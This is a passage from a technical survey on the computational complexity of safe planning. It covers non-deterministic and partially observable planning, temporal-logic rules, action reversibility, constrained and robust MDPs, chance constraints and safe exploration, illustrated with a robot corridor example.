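Forbidden states therefore leave the class unchanged in both cases, and the difference between PSPACE and EXPTIME comes from the uncertain outcomes.

Planning becomes EXPTIME-hard when choices and uncertain outcomes alternate over exponentially long runs. Uncertain outcomes alone are not enough. If each state has only one available action, the planner only has to check whether some path leads to a fail state, which is a problem in PSPACE. Rintanen also shows that planning stays in PSPACE if actions are deterministic and only the initial state is uncertain, provided that the agent can see which initial state it is in. The planner can then handle the possible initial states one at a time and reuse its memory.

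### When plans have to be short

Many practical tasks need only short plans. If plan length is limited to some polynomial in the length of the task description, planning with deterministic actions and complete information is NP-complete, as Haslum and Jonsson note in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*. The problem is in NP because a candidate plan is short enough to write down and check in polynomial time.

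With uncertain but observable outcomes, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) reports this for actions with probabilities, and the argument also works without them. A policy for twenty steps may have a million branches, so writing it all down would take a lot of memory. But the planner can search the branches one at a time and store only the current one.

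Hardness follows from the standard PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether there is a value of *x*₁ such that for every value of *x*₂ there is a value of *x*₃, and so on, that makes a given formula true. In the planning version, actions set *x*₁, *x*₃ and the other odd variables, while outcomes set the even ones. The final state is a fail state if the formula is false.

A fixed list of actions is different because all the choices come before any of the outcomes. For lists of polynomial length, Haslum and Jonsson give an algorithm that guesses the list and then explores each possible execution in polynomial memory. They leave open whether the problem is PSPACE-hard. It probably isn't, because one bad execution is enough to rule out a list and is short enough to write down. The problem is therefore only one step above NP, in the class of questions with one "exists" (a list) followed by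 one "for all" (its executions).

### Which differences have proofs

The time hierarchy theorem implies that P and EXPTIME differ. Its proof constructs a machine that takes the description of a faster machine, runs that machine on its own description, and gives the opposite answer. This slower machine disagrees with every faster one on at least one input, so it solves a problem that none of them can. It follows that no EXPTIME-hard problem, including non-deterministic planning, has a polynomial-time algorithm, whatever the answer to P versus NP. For some constant *c* > 0, every correct algorithm for non-deterministic planning needs at least 2 to the power *n*ᶜ steps on some inputs of length *n*, for infinitely many *n*.

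Deterministic planning has no known lower bound of this kind, since P might equal PSPACE. Nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME either, so deterministic planning might be as hard as non-deterministic planning. But P and EXPTIME are known to differ, so PSPACE can't equal both.

Complexity theory advanced quickly in 2026 without settling either question. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns computations built from additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent after the proofs, and thinks a proof of P ≠ NP itself could follow soon.

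Williams (2025) made progress on P versus PSPACE in *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space* by proving that any *t*-step computation on a multitape Turing machine can be done in roughly √(*t* log *t*) memory. The previous bound, *t* / log *t*, had stood for fifty years. Lowering the exponent of *t* from one half to arbitrarily close to zero would prove that P and PSPACE differ.

Relying on unproved separations is risky. Many hardness results depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, and those results lost their support.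 The refutation didn't affect the lower bound for non-deterministic planning, which doesn't depend on any such hypothesis.

The refutation has no practical use so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Worst-case bounds can also make planning problems look harder than they are in practice. EXPTIME-hardness means every algorithm is slow on some planning problems, but the problems a delivery robot faces may not be among them.

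### When the agent cannot see the state

Without full observation, the planner must track a belief state, the set of states the agent might be in. With *n* yes/no facts, there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states. Five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets. The corridor's 25 states form 33,554,432 sets.

Planning with no observation is called conformant planning. A plan is again a fixed list of actions, because the agent has no observations to branch on. Suppose the robot cannot tell which lane it is in, but stepping in at the wall has no effect instead of being impossible. After the first walk, it is in lane 1 or lane 2 of column 2. Stepping in three times takes it to lane 4 in either case, and three more walks bring it safely to column 5. The list works because the steps in reduce the belief state to a single state. Under the original rules, the same list fails because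 a robot that starts stepping in from lane 2 reaches the wall after two steps and cannot take the third.

Haslum and Jonsson proved that conformant planning is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The upper bound follows from Bylander's argument, applied to sets of states (belief states) instead of single states. An action may have several outcomes, but it turns each belief state into exactly one new belief state, so planning over belief states is deterministic. A plan may need almost 2^(2ⁿ) actions, but the planner can guess them one by one and store only the current belief state and a step counter, which both fit in exponential memory.

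For the lower bound, Haslum and Jonsson start from the EXPSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a text pattern matches every possible string. The pattern may contain instructions such as "repeat this part 1,000 times". Each letter becomes an action, and the ways a pattern-matching program could process that letter become the action's outcomes. A plan is then a string that the program rejects however it proceeds, so a plan exists exactly when some string doesn't match the pattern.

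Rintanen's proof simulates a machine with an exponentially long tape. The planning problem's description is too short to include a fact about every cell, so it tracks only one "watched" cell. In the initial state, the watched cell could be any cell on the tape, and the planner never learns which. Each action is correct only if a particular symbol is under the head. If a different symbol is there, the plan fails in the case where the watched cell is the one under the head. A plan that works in every case therefore has to be right about the whole tape. All the actions are deterministic, so uncertainty about the initial state is enough for EXPSPACE-hardness if the agent can't observe anything.

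With partial observation, the agent learns something about its state but not everything. In the original corridor, a sensor that detects contact with the wall is enough. In column 2, the robot steps in until it touches the wall, then walks.

In general, planning is hardest under partial observation, where Rintanen proved it 2-EXPTIME-complete. Problems in 2-EXPTIME can be solved in 2^(2^*p*(*n*)) steps, where *p* is a polynomial. The upper bound comes from treating each belief state as a single state of a fully observable problem. This problem is again non-deterministic, because an action followed by an observation can lead to a different belief state for each thing the agent might observe. Running a polynomial-time algorithm on 2^(2ⁿ) belief states takes doubly exponential time.

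The hardness proof combines the watched cell with "exists" and "for all" steps. To exclude loops, it also needs a counter that goes up to about 2^(2ⁿ). That counter has about 2ⁿ binary digits, too many for a short problem description. Rintanen instead watches a single digit, hides from the planner which one it is, and requires the planner to name, at every step, the digit that changes from 0 to 1. A mistake about the watched digit is detected, and any digit could be the watched one, so a valid plan has to count correctly.

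Hidden information raises the memory requirement exponentially, and uncertain outcomes introduce alternation between choices and outcomes. If actions are deterministic, partial observation raises the complexity from PSPACE only to EXPSPACE. If outcomes are also uncertain, the two effects combine and raise it to 2-EXPTIME. Hierarchy theorems show that PSPACE differs from EXPSPACE and that EXPTIME differs from 2-EXPTIME, but it has not been proved that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME.

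Avoiding fail states is again as hard as reaching a goal. The simulated machine can count its steps on its tape and reject when it reaches its step limit, so rejection and false claims can serve as the fail states.

All of these problems are decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer eventually. But Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists if the agent observes nothing and the plan only has to succeed with a given probability strictly between 0 and 1. A longer plan may always raise the probability of success a little further, so the planner can't stop searching at any particular length. If success has to be certain, the exact probabilities don't matter, and the finite number of belief states limits the length of the search.

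### Rules about the whole history

A set of fail states can't directly express every safety rule. Whether a cleaning robot may enter an operating theatre might depend on whether it has disinfected its wheels since it last left the building. The current position of the robot doesn't settle the matter, so the planner has to remember part of the history. (The dont-disturb constraint of Weld and Etzioni also refers to the past, but only to the initial state. If the planner knows that state, it can work out in advance which conditions to protect.)

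Planners often express such rules in LTLf, a logic for finite runs with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". In *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, De Giacomo and Rubin (2018) analyzed separately how the problem's complexity grows with the rule and with the domain, which is the description of facts and actions. Separating them is useful because domains tend to be large and rules short. For both strong and strong cyclic policies, the problem is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain and 2-EXPTIME-complete in the size of the rule.

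Their method first translates the rule into an automaton, which reads a run step by step and tracks how much of the rule the run has satisfied. The planner combines the automaton's states with the domain's and solves the resulting game by working backwards. The translation initially produces a non-deterministic automaton that may be exponentially larger than the rule. Making it deterministic can increase its size exponentially again, which accounts for the double exponential.

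The planner can't skip the second translation, because a non-deterministic automaton may guess the future. Take the rule "from some point on, the door stays shut". The automaton can check this rule by guessing the moment after which the door never opens. An agent can't act on this guess, because later outcomes determine whether it was right. With deterministic actions, the plan determines the whole run in advance, so guessing does no harm and the problem stays in PSPACE.

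De Giacomo and Rubin also construct a problem in which the agent needs an enormous memory during execution. Random outcomes produce a series of *n*-bit words, then a marker and one final word. The agent must announce whether the final word occurred earlier, so it has to remember which of the 2ⁿ possible words it has seen. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of seen words. For *n* = 10, that number has 309 digits, although the length of the rule grows only with the square of *n*.

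Typical rules require much less computation than the worst case. For a plain goal condition, the computation grows only polynomially with the condition's size. De Giacomo and Rubin point out that common rules for business processes translate directly into very small deterministic automata, and that even when the planner needs the second translation, it often causes no exponential growth.

### Whether an action can be undone

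Some planners try to stay safe by preferring actions that the agent can undo, since an agent that can always go back doesn't get stuck. But establishing that an action is reversible can be as hard as finding a safe policy. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) studies two versions of the property. An action is weakly reversible if, after each of its outcomes, some policy might return the agent to the state it left. It is strongly reversible if some policy is guaranteed to do so, with repeated attempts allowed. In both versions, the condition must hold for every state that satisfies a given formula and in which the agent can take the action.

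Weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, like reversibility for deterministic actions, because the planner only has to find one favourable path back from each outcome. Strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete. To prove hardness, Med and colleagues add a blank state to an arbitrary planning problem. One new action leads from the blank state to the initial state, and another leads from any goal state back to the blank state. The first action is strongly reversible exactly when the original problem has a strong cyclic policy. Exponential time is also enough to decide strong reversibility, because there are at most exponentially many starting states and the planner can solve each case separately in exponential time.

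They also consider a uniform version, in which a single policy has to undo the action from every starting state. Suppose the agent can reach state *C* after taking the action in either state *A* or state *B*. A policy based only on the current state can't determine whether to return to *A* or *B*, so the planner has to keep the two return routes separate. Med and colleagues place this problem between EXPTIME and NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but the exact class remains open. In their proof, the proposed solution is a complete policy of exponential size.

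The table gives the class for which each problem is complete, unless it says otherwise. "Several starts" means that the initial state is uncertain.

| Problem | Deterministic actions | Non-deterministic actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation, goal or avoidance | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Full observation, polynomially many steps | NP | PSPACE |
| No observation, several starts | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
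| Partial observation, several starts | EXPSPACE | 2-EXPTIME |
| LTLf rule, by size of domain | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| LTLf rule, by size of rule | PSPACE | 2-EXPTIME |
| Undoing an action, possibly | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Undoing an action, with a guarantee | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Undoing an action, with a guarantee and one policy for all starts | PSPACE-hard | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME |

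## Probabilities and limits on risk

A ban on fail states doesn't help a planner choose once every option carries some risk. In column 3 of the corridor, no policy starting in lane 1 or lane 2 is safe, so a planner given only the possible outcomes treats the two states alike. With probabilities, the planner can distinguish them. If the robot slips on one walk in ten, it falls in 1 per cent of runs from lane 2 and 19 per cent of runs from lane 1.

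A planner may also accept some risk even when it could do more to avoid it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that in most environments there is a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. A planner that requires certainty would have to leave such a system switched off. In other cases, a safe policy exists but gives up too much performance. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, give the example of surveillance drones, which should return to base regularly for inspection and recharging. Staying out longer may improve the surveillance enough to justify occasionally losing a drone.

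Planners usually model such trade-offs as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each outcome of an action has a known probability.

### Fixed rules in a probabilistic model

Weld and Etzioni asked how an agent can avoid harmful actions without needing too much computation. A 2001 reply applied their idea to MDPs, for agents that decide when to act alone and when to leave a decision to a person. An ordinary MDP planner weighs harm against reward, so a large enough reward can justify any harm. People who deal with such an agent may want a guarantee that doesn't depend on how its designers set the rewards. The reply added four types of constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour, and modified the standard MDP algorithms to enforce them. It included results from a real deployment and a proof that the new algorithm is correct.

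Prohibitions add little work to solving an MDP. The planner can forbid an action in a given state by deleting it there. To forbid a set of states, it can run backward propagation, delete every bad action, and then look for the best policy among the actions that remain. Requirements can add more work. If the agent must visit *k* places in any order, the planner has to record which ones the agent has already visited, which can multiply the number of states by 2ᵏ.

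### Constrained MDPs and linear programming

In a constrained MDP, the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total of one quantity, such as time, among those that keep the expected total of another, such as damage, within a limit *B*. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that this is manageable because both expected totals are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. The planner can therefore use linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities.

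The unknowns are the frequencies *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Let *c* be the cost to minimise, *d* the cost under the budget, μ(*s*) the probability of starting in *s*, and P(*s* | *s′*, *a′*) the probability that action *a′* leads from *s′* to *s*. The linear program is:

- Minimise Σ *c*(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions.
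- For every state *s* in which the agent still has to act, Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = μ(*s*) + Σ P(*s* | *s′*, *a′*) *x*(*s′*, *a′*).
- Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B*.
- No frequency is negative.

Under the equations in the second line, the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it. If runs can last forever, the planner multiplies P by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later steps less weight and keeps the sums finite. The planner then uses the solution to build a policy that takes action *a* in state *s* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) / Σ *x*(*s*, *a′*).

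To limit the risk of failure, the planner sets *d*(*s*, *a*) to the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads directly to a fail state. If a run ends when it reaches a fail state, it can fail at most once, so the sum in the third line is the probability of failure.

The program has one unknown for each pair of a state and an available action, and one equation for each state. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programs have existed for decades, but the number of arithmetic steps they take depends on how many digits the probabilities and costs have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithm as strongly polynomial if the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints, and the numbers in the calculation stay reasonably short. Yinyu Ye found such an algorithm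 for MDPs in 2011, but only for a fixed discount factor.

Whether linear programming in general has a strongly polynomial algorithm was long a major open problem in optimisation. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released such an algorithm, found by AI, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). A constrained MDP is a linear program whatever its discount factor, so extra digits in the probabilities and costs need not add arithmetic steps. But the algorithm doesn't make the program smaller. With thirty lamps, the corridor's linear program has more than 20 billion unknowns, and in general the program's size grows exponentially with the length of a succinct description.

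### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose the robot is in column 2, lane 2, each walk slips with probability 0.1, and the risk of a fall must not exceed 1 per cent. The planner minimizes the number of actions, counting a run that ends early in the stairwell as if the robot had walked to the end. Since the robot cannot step in later, the only choice is how many times to step in before it walks.

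| Steps in before walking | Total actions | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.8% |
| One | 4 | 0.1% |
| Two | 5 | 0% |

Walking at once carries a risk of 2.8 per cent, above the limit of 1 per cent, because two or three slips in three walks put the robot in the stairwell. Taking one step in first lowers the risk to 0.1 per cent, which leaves most of the allowance unused. The planner can use the rest by choosing between the two at random. If the robot walks at once with probability *p* and otherwise takes one step in first, its risk in per cent is 2.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which equals 1 when *p* is 1/3. The average run then takes 3⅔ actions instead of 4, and no other policy within the limit takes fewer on average.

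The linear program finds this policy without comparing the options one by one. In its solution, the robot walks from column 2, lane 2 with frequency 1/3 and steps in with frequency 2/3. The other frequencies follow from the equations. The robot walks from lane 1 of column 3 in one run in thirty and from lane 1 of column 4 in one in fifteen. A tenth of those walks end in the stairwell, so the total risk is exactly 1 per cent.

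With a single budget, the planner needs to randomise in at most one state. Some optimal solution of the linear program has no more positive unknowns than there are equations and budgets combined. Each state the agent visits needs one positive frequency, so a single budget allows at most one extra, for a second action in one state.

A robot that always behaves the same way would have to take the step in. Comparing three options is easy, but the problem quickly gets harder as more decisions share one budget for expected damage. Suppose the robot crosses several corridors, each with a shortcut that saves time but adds some expected damage. If the robot may randomise, the planner ranks the shortcuts by time saved per unit of expected damage and accepts them in that order until the next one would exceed the budget. The robot then takes that shortcut with the probability that uses up the remaining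 budget.

Without randomisation, this method can fail. Suppose the budget is 10 units, and three shortcuts cause 6, 5 and 5 units of damage and save 7, 5 and 5 minutes. The robot takes the first shortcut because it ranks highest, but then neither of the others fits within the budget, so it saves only 7 minutes. Taking the other two would save 10. A robot that randomises would save 11 on average, by always taking the first shortcut and taking the second with probability 4/5. Without randomisation, the planner in general has to search among combinations of shortcuts, and thirty shortcuts have more than a billion combinations.

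This is the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. It is NP-hard, so forbidding randomisation turns a problem that can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states into one that probably can't. Every NP-hardness result for MDPs below also measures difficulty relative to the number of states, so the problem remains hard even if the planner has a complete list of them. An exponential number of states is a separate difficulty, and it already makes planning with observable non-deterministic actions EXPTIME-complete.

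### Limits on the chance of overspending

A limit on expected cost can allow rare disasters. If the limit is 1, a plan may incur a cost of 1 in every run, or a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of the bad event. In Lu and Yi's version, the total cost of a run must be at most *d* with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the bad event is entering a fail state, a chance constraint is no harder than a limit on an expected cost, as in the corridor example. The planner only has to end the run there, or add one yes/no fact that records the failure. A chance constraint is harder when the bad event is a total cost above *d*. How much more cost the agent can incur then depends on the total so far, which the state doesn't record. The probability of exceeding *d* is also not a sum of separate contributions from each action, so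 the linear program no longer applies.

Lu and Yi prove that finding the best non-randomising policy is NP-hard even if all transitions are deterministic and known. They translate a knapsack problem into a chain of states, one for each item. In each state the agent can take the item, which adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, or skip it. Both actions lead to the next state, and the cost limit equals the knapsack's capacity. The proof scales the rewards and costs to cancel out discounting. Because nothing is random, a policy exceeds the cost limit with probability 0 or 1, so the chance constraint permits exactly the selections that fit in the knapsack.

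Allowing randomisation wouldn't make this example easier. If the agent may exceed the cap with probability δ, the best policy is to take every item with probability δ and otherwise take the best selection that fits under the cap. To find that selection, the planner still has to solve the knapsack problem. The problem is therefore hard because of the cap on each run's total, even when outcomes are certain and randomisation is allowed.

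Knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers are long. With small whole-number weights, a planner can fill in a table with one entry for each item and each amount of remaining capacity. Lu and Yi use the same idea for chance constraints. They round the budget to a grid and let *q*(*s*, *b*, *h*) be the probability of overspending when the agent is in state *s* at step *h* with rounded budget *b* left. For a given policy that takes action *a* there, the table satisfies

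*q*(*s*, *b*, *h*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *q*(*s′*, *b* − *w*, *h* + 1)

where *w* is the rounded cost of the action. The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. At the last step, *q* is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. Discounting makes the costs after some number of steps negligible, so the table can stop there.

Lu and Yi round the available budget down and every cost up. Any policy that passes the rounded test therefore satisfies the original limit, but the test can reject a good policy whose total cost often ends up just below *d*. The table grows in proportion to the number of budget levels or, with several budgets, to the product of their numbers of levels.

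Once the remaining budget is part of the state, overspending is an ordinary fail state, and a linear program can find the best randomised policy. Rounding the budget up and expenses down gives an approximation scheme. Every policy within the original limit is still allowed, so the result is at least as good as the best of them, but it may exceed the budget by about one rounding unit per step. Finer rounding reduces the excess but enlarges the table of states and remaining budgets. Lu and Yi look for policies that don't randomise, and the table alone is not enough to find the best of these. They assume that a solver can find it, but do not claim that the solver runs in polynomial time.

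A cruder method replaces the chance constraint with a limit on the expected cost. If costs are never negative and the expected total is at most δ*d*, the total exceeds *d* with probability at most δ. This limit is stricter than necessary. Lu and Yi measured the resulting loss on a simulated power network with a battery, where the probability of too much overloading had to stay below 15 per cent. The best mixture of policies under the expected-cost limit earned 4.455, against 4.464 for the best policy under the chance constraint. The difference was 0.2 per cent, but the method does not guarantee such a small loss in general.

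### Spending the risk allowance on purpose

A limit on the probability of failure can encourage failures if failed runs have a low cost. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* with a single decision between two actions. One costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25 per cent, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action half the time, so half of all runs are certain to fail.

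Their simulated delivery robot behaves in the same way. It has to reach its target with at least 60 per cent probability and use little energy. Under the standard solution, the robot sometimes gives up on the delivery, which saves energy, and takes a long but safe route in the other runs. Schmid and colleagues argue that the energy a crashed vehicle uses is irrelevant, so they leave the energy used in failed runs out of the objective. Their policy used 19.7 units of energy on average in successful runs, compared with 21.8 for the standard one.

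The change makes planning harder, because whether a cost counts depends on how the run ends. Schmid and colleagues therefore add the accumulated cost to the state, which makes the problem a constrained MDP again. In the corridor, counting a fall as a completed run has a similar purpose. Otherwise, a robot that slipped twice in a row would finish one action early, and its fall would improve the average.

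### When the best policy needs a memory

A safe policy never has to remember how the agent reached its current state, and neither does an optimal policy for a constrained MDP with discounted costs. Other limits can make memory necessary. Xuan and Wang construct a small case in which the agent should reach a target as often as possible but must also visit a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.9. The agent begins in one of two places with equal probability:

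- From the first place, it can go to the target, where it stays forever, or try for the checkpoint. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and afterwards the agent is back where it started.
- From the second place, it can go to the target or to another checkpoint, and it stays forever in whichever it chooses.

At the first place, the agent should keep trying for the checkpoint until it gets there, then go to the target. This achieves both aims with certainty, but the agent must remember whether it has visited the checkpoint. At the second place, it can achieve only one aim, and it should choose the target with probability 0.2. Overall, it visits a checkpoint with probability 0.9 and reaches the target with probability 0.6. Without randomisation, it would always have to choose the checkpoint at the second place, and would reach the target with probability only 0.5.

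Recording one extra fact, whether the agent has visited a checkpoint, provides the missing memory. Xuan and Wang prove that a similar construction works for any pair of tasks whose completion can be recognized after finitely many steps. The planner adds a record of progress on both tasks to the state and solves a linear program. After completing one task, the agent works only on the other.

### Limits that hold after every history

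The coin-tossing robot stays within its 1 per cent limit only on average. If the coin sends it straight ahead, its risk is 2.8 per cent, and if it then slips on the first walk, the risk rises to 19 per cent. Lower risk in other runs keeps the average within the limit but does not reduce the danger to the robot beside the stairs.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, rule out such compensation. After every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost from then on must be at most θ(*s*), a limit that depends on the current state *s*. If θ were 1 per cent everywhere in the corridor, the robot would have to take both steps in. If it took only one, two slips would bring it to column 4, lane 1, where its last walk has a 10 per cent risk. A designer who wants to permit any risk must therefore set higher limits in the states next to the stairs.

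These limits can also make memory useful. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where it can take an action that earns reward but counts against the limits. The limit for state 1 is zero, while the limits for states 2 and 3 permit the action. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, must never take the action, because the agent might have come from state 1. A history-dependent policy takes it exactly when the agent came from state 2.

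Finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. Gan and Mandal prove this with 3-SAT, the problem of choosing truth values that satisfy a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives such as "*x* is true" or "*y* is false". In their construction, a clause is picked at random, and the policy chooses one of its alternatives and moves to a state for that alternative's variable. There it can take a "high" action, which brings a reward and an equal cost, or a "low" action, which brings neither.

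An alternative of the form "*x* is true" earns a reward on the way to *x*'s state but uses up the whole cost limit, so the policy must take the low action there. An alternative of the form "*x* is false" earns its reward only through the high action. A stationary policy has to take the same action in *x*'s state whichever clause led there. Its choices therefore assign a truth value to each variable, with "low" for true and "high" for false, and it earns the full reward from every clause only if the assignment satisfies them all. It is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than, say, 90 per cent of the clauses. Finding a near-optimal policy is therefore also NP-hard, even if the policy may exceed the limits slightly.

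A policy with memory avoids the conflict because it can take the low action after one clause and the high action after another. Gan and Mandal show that, for a fixed discount factor, near-optimal history-dependent policies can be found in time polynomial in the number of states. This is surprising because a table of the policy would need an entry for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially.

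Their method, value-set iteration, works with a set of pairs for each state instead of a list of histories. A pair (*v*₁, *v*₂) belongs to the set of state *s* if some policy that respects all the limits achieves expected reward *v*₁ and expected cost *v*₂ from there. The algorithm starts with sets that are certainly too large and repeatedly removes pairs. It keeps a pair for *s* only if it passes two tests:

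- The cost *v*₂ is at most θ(*s*).
- The planner can choose action probabilities for *s*, and a pair from the current set of each possible next state, such that the immediate reward and cost plus γ times the expected next pair give exactly (*v*₁, *v*₂).

The sets shrink towards the achievable pairs, much as the candidate set shrinks in the simpler method for finding safe states.

While acting, the agent keeps a target pair of numbers instead of its whole history. It starts with the highest-reward pair in the initial state's set. At each step, it finds action probabilities and pairs for the possible next states that together produce its target. It then chooses an action at random with those probabilities and takes the pair for the state it enters as its new target.

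The exact sets are polygons that can have exponentially many edges, so Gan and Mandal round them outwards to a grid with spacing (1 − γ) × min(ε, δ/2). Each iteration removes at least one grid point from some state's set, or the algorithm stops, so the number of iterations is at most the number of grid points times the number of states. A linear program tests each point. The resulting policy earns within ε of the best possible reward and exceeds each limit by at most δ.

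A polynomial-time algorithm can still require a lot of computation. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the grid has about four million points per state, and this number grows exponentially with the number of different costs that have limits. Gan and Mandal's implementation avoids testing most of the points. In their demonstration, which has only four states and five actions, the sets converged after 37 rounds.

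### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these methods rely on known probabilities, which a designer usually must estimate from limited data. A robust MDP contains a set of possible probability models, and the planner minimises expected cost under the worst of them. A non-deterministic action is the extreme case, in which any distribution over the listed outcomes is possible.

The difficulty depends largely on whether the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Sets that allow this are called rectangular. Suppose a wet patch in column 2, 3 or 4 raises the probability of a slip there from 0.1 to 0.5, but the planner doesn't know which column is wet. If a robot walks immediately from column 2, lane 2, it falls with probability 0.1 wherever the patch is. A rectangular model can't represent the fact that only one column is wet, so it allows a slip probability of 0.5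 in all three, which raises the worst-case risk to 0.5.

This pessimism makes the problem manageable because the planner can compute the value of each state, where lower is better, as a minimum over actions of a maximum over probabilities, like the rule for finding safe states. Asadi and colleagues study rectangular sets in which each probability may differ from its estimate by at most a given amount. They prove that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, is strongly polynomial for these sets if the discount factor is fixed. The algorithm quickly finds the worst case for a single action by sorting the possible next states by value and shifting as much probability as the set allows from the lowest values to the highest. A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming doesn't directly give this result, because a linear program cannot directly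 express the alternation of minimum and maximum.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that without rectangularity, finding even a near-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, although the set of models is finite. A planner can easily evaluate a given policy by testing it on each model in turn, but it is hard to find one policy that does well on all of them.

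Improving a policy in small steps doesn't solve the problem either. Kitamura and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and two possible models, in which a common method of this kind can get stuck near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, while another policy costs only 0.1. Every small change to the first policy makes it worse under at least one of the models. The example refutes the claim in earlier papers that the method always approaches the optimum.

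Combining uncertain probabilities with several budgets is hard even if the set is rectangular. Kitamura and colleagues prove that it is then NP-hard to decide whether any stationary policy stays within every budget. Different budgets can have different worst-case models, so the planner has no single worst case to plan for. By contrast, a linear program can handle several budgets when the probabilities are known, and the planner can use the alternating rule when the set is rectangular and there is a single cost.

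### Keeping a way back

An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment faces the same difficulty, but with a probability for each model. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe if an agent recalled at a random moment can return home with at least a required probability. They prove by a reduction from 3-SAT that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general.

An agent may be unable to return safely even if a way home exists in every possible model. For example, the way back may lead through either of two places with equal probability. If the agent doesn't know which, it has to commit to a return policy that may be wrong. Averaging the models is also misleading. Suppose a robot's motor is broken with probability one half. In the averaged model, every attempt to move succeeds half the time, so the robot always gets home eventually, even though a robot with a broken motor never would.

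Moldovan and Abbeel make the averaged model usable by adding a penalty for every action whose outcome is uncertain. If the agent doesn't know whether a move is possible and gives it probability *p*, the penalty is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = ½. They prove that the chance of returning home calculated this way is never higher than the true chance. Any policy whose calculated chance is high enough is therefore safe, though the planner may reject other safe policies. The planner first computes the best way home from every state, then solves a constrained MDP to plan the exploration.

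The resulting policies usually randomise their choice of actions, and in practice the agent sometimes wandered without exploring much. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore had it always take the safest of the actions the policy proposed.

They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain, where it could descend steep slopes but not climb back up. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. When it had to keep a 98 per cent chance of being able to return, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did without the constraint, and at 70 per cent it learned about eleven times as much. A rover that used the averaged model without penalising uncertainty did as badly as one with no constraint. On a grid of 5,000 squares, planning each step took about six seconds at the 98 per cent level and less than two seconds without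 the constraint.

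## Searching forward for a safe policy

Linear programs for MDPs, like backward propagation, cover every state, including those the agent will never enter. A planner that knows where the agent starts can work forward instead. It examines only the states that its choices can lead to, and it stops as soon as it has one safe policy. Even in the corridor with thirty lamps, the safe policy from column 1, lane 2 reaches only 14 states if the lamps never change during the run.

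### One action per state, every outcome per action

Forward planners often treat a problem as an AND/OR graph. An OR node is a state, where the planner needs only one good action. An AND node is an action in a particular state, and the planner has to cover all of its outcomes. In the game against the imaginary opponent, the planner moves at the OR nodes and the opponent at the AND nodes. Bonet and Hansen, in *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, define a solution as a part of this graph that meets three conditions:

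- It contains the initial state.
- For each state in it where the agent still has to act, it contains exactly one action.
- For each action in it, it contains every outcome.

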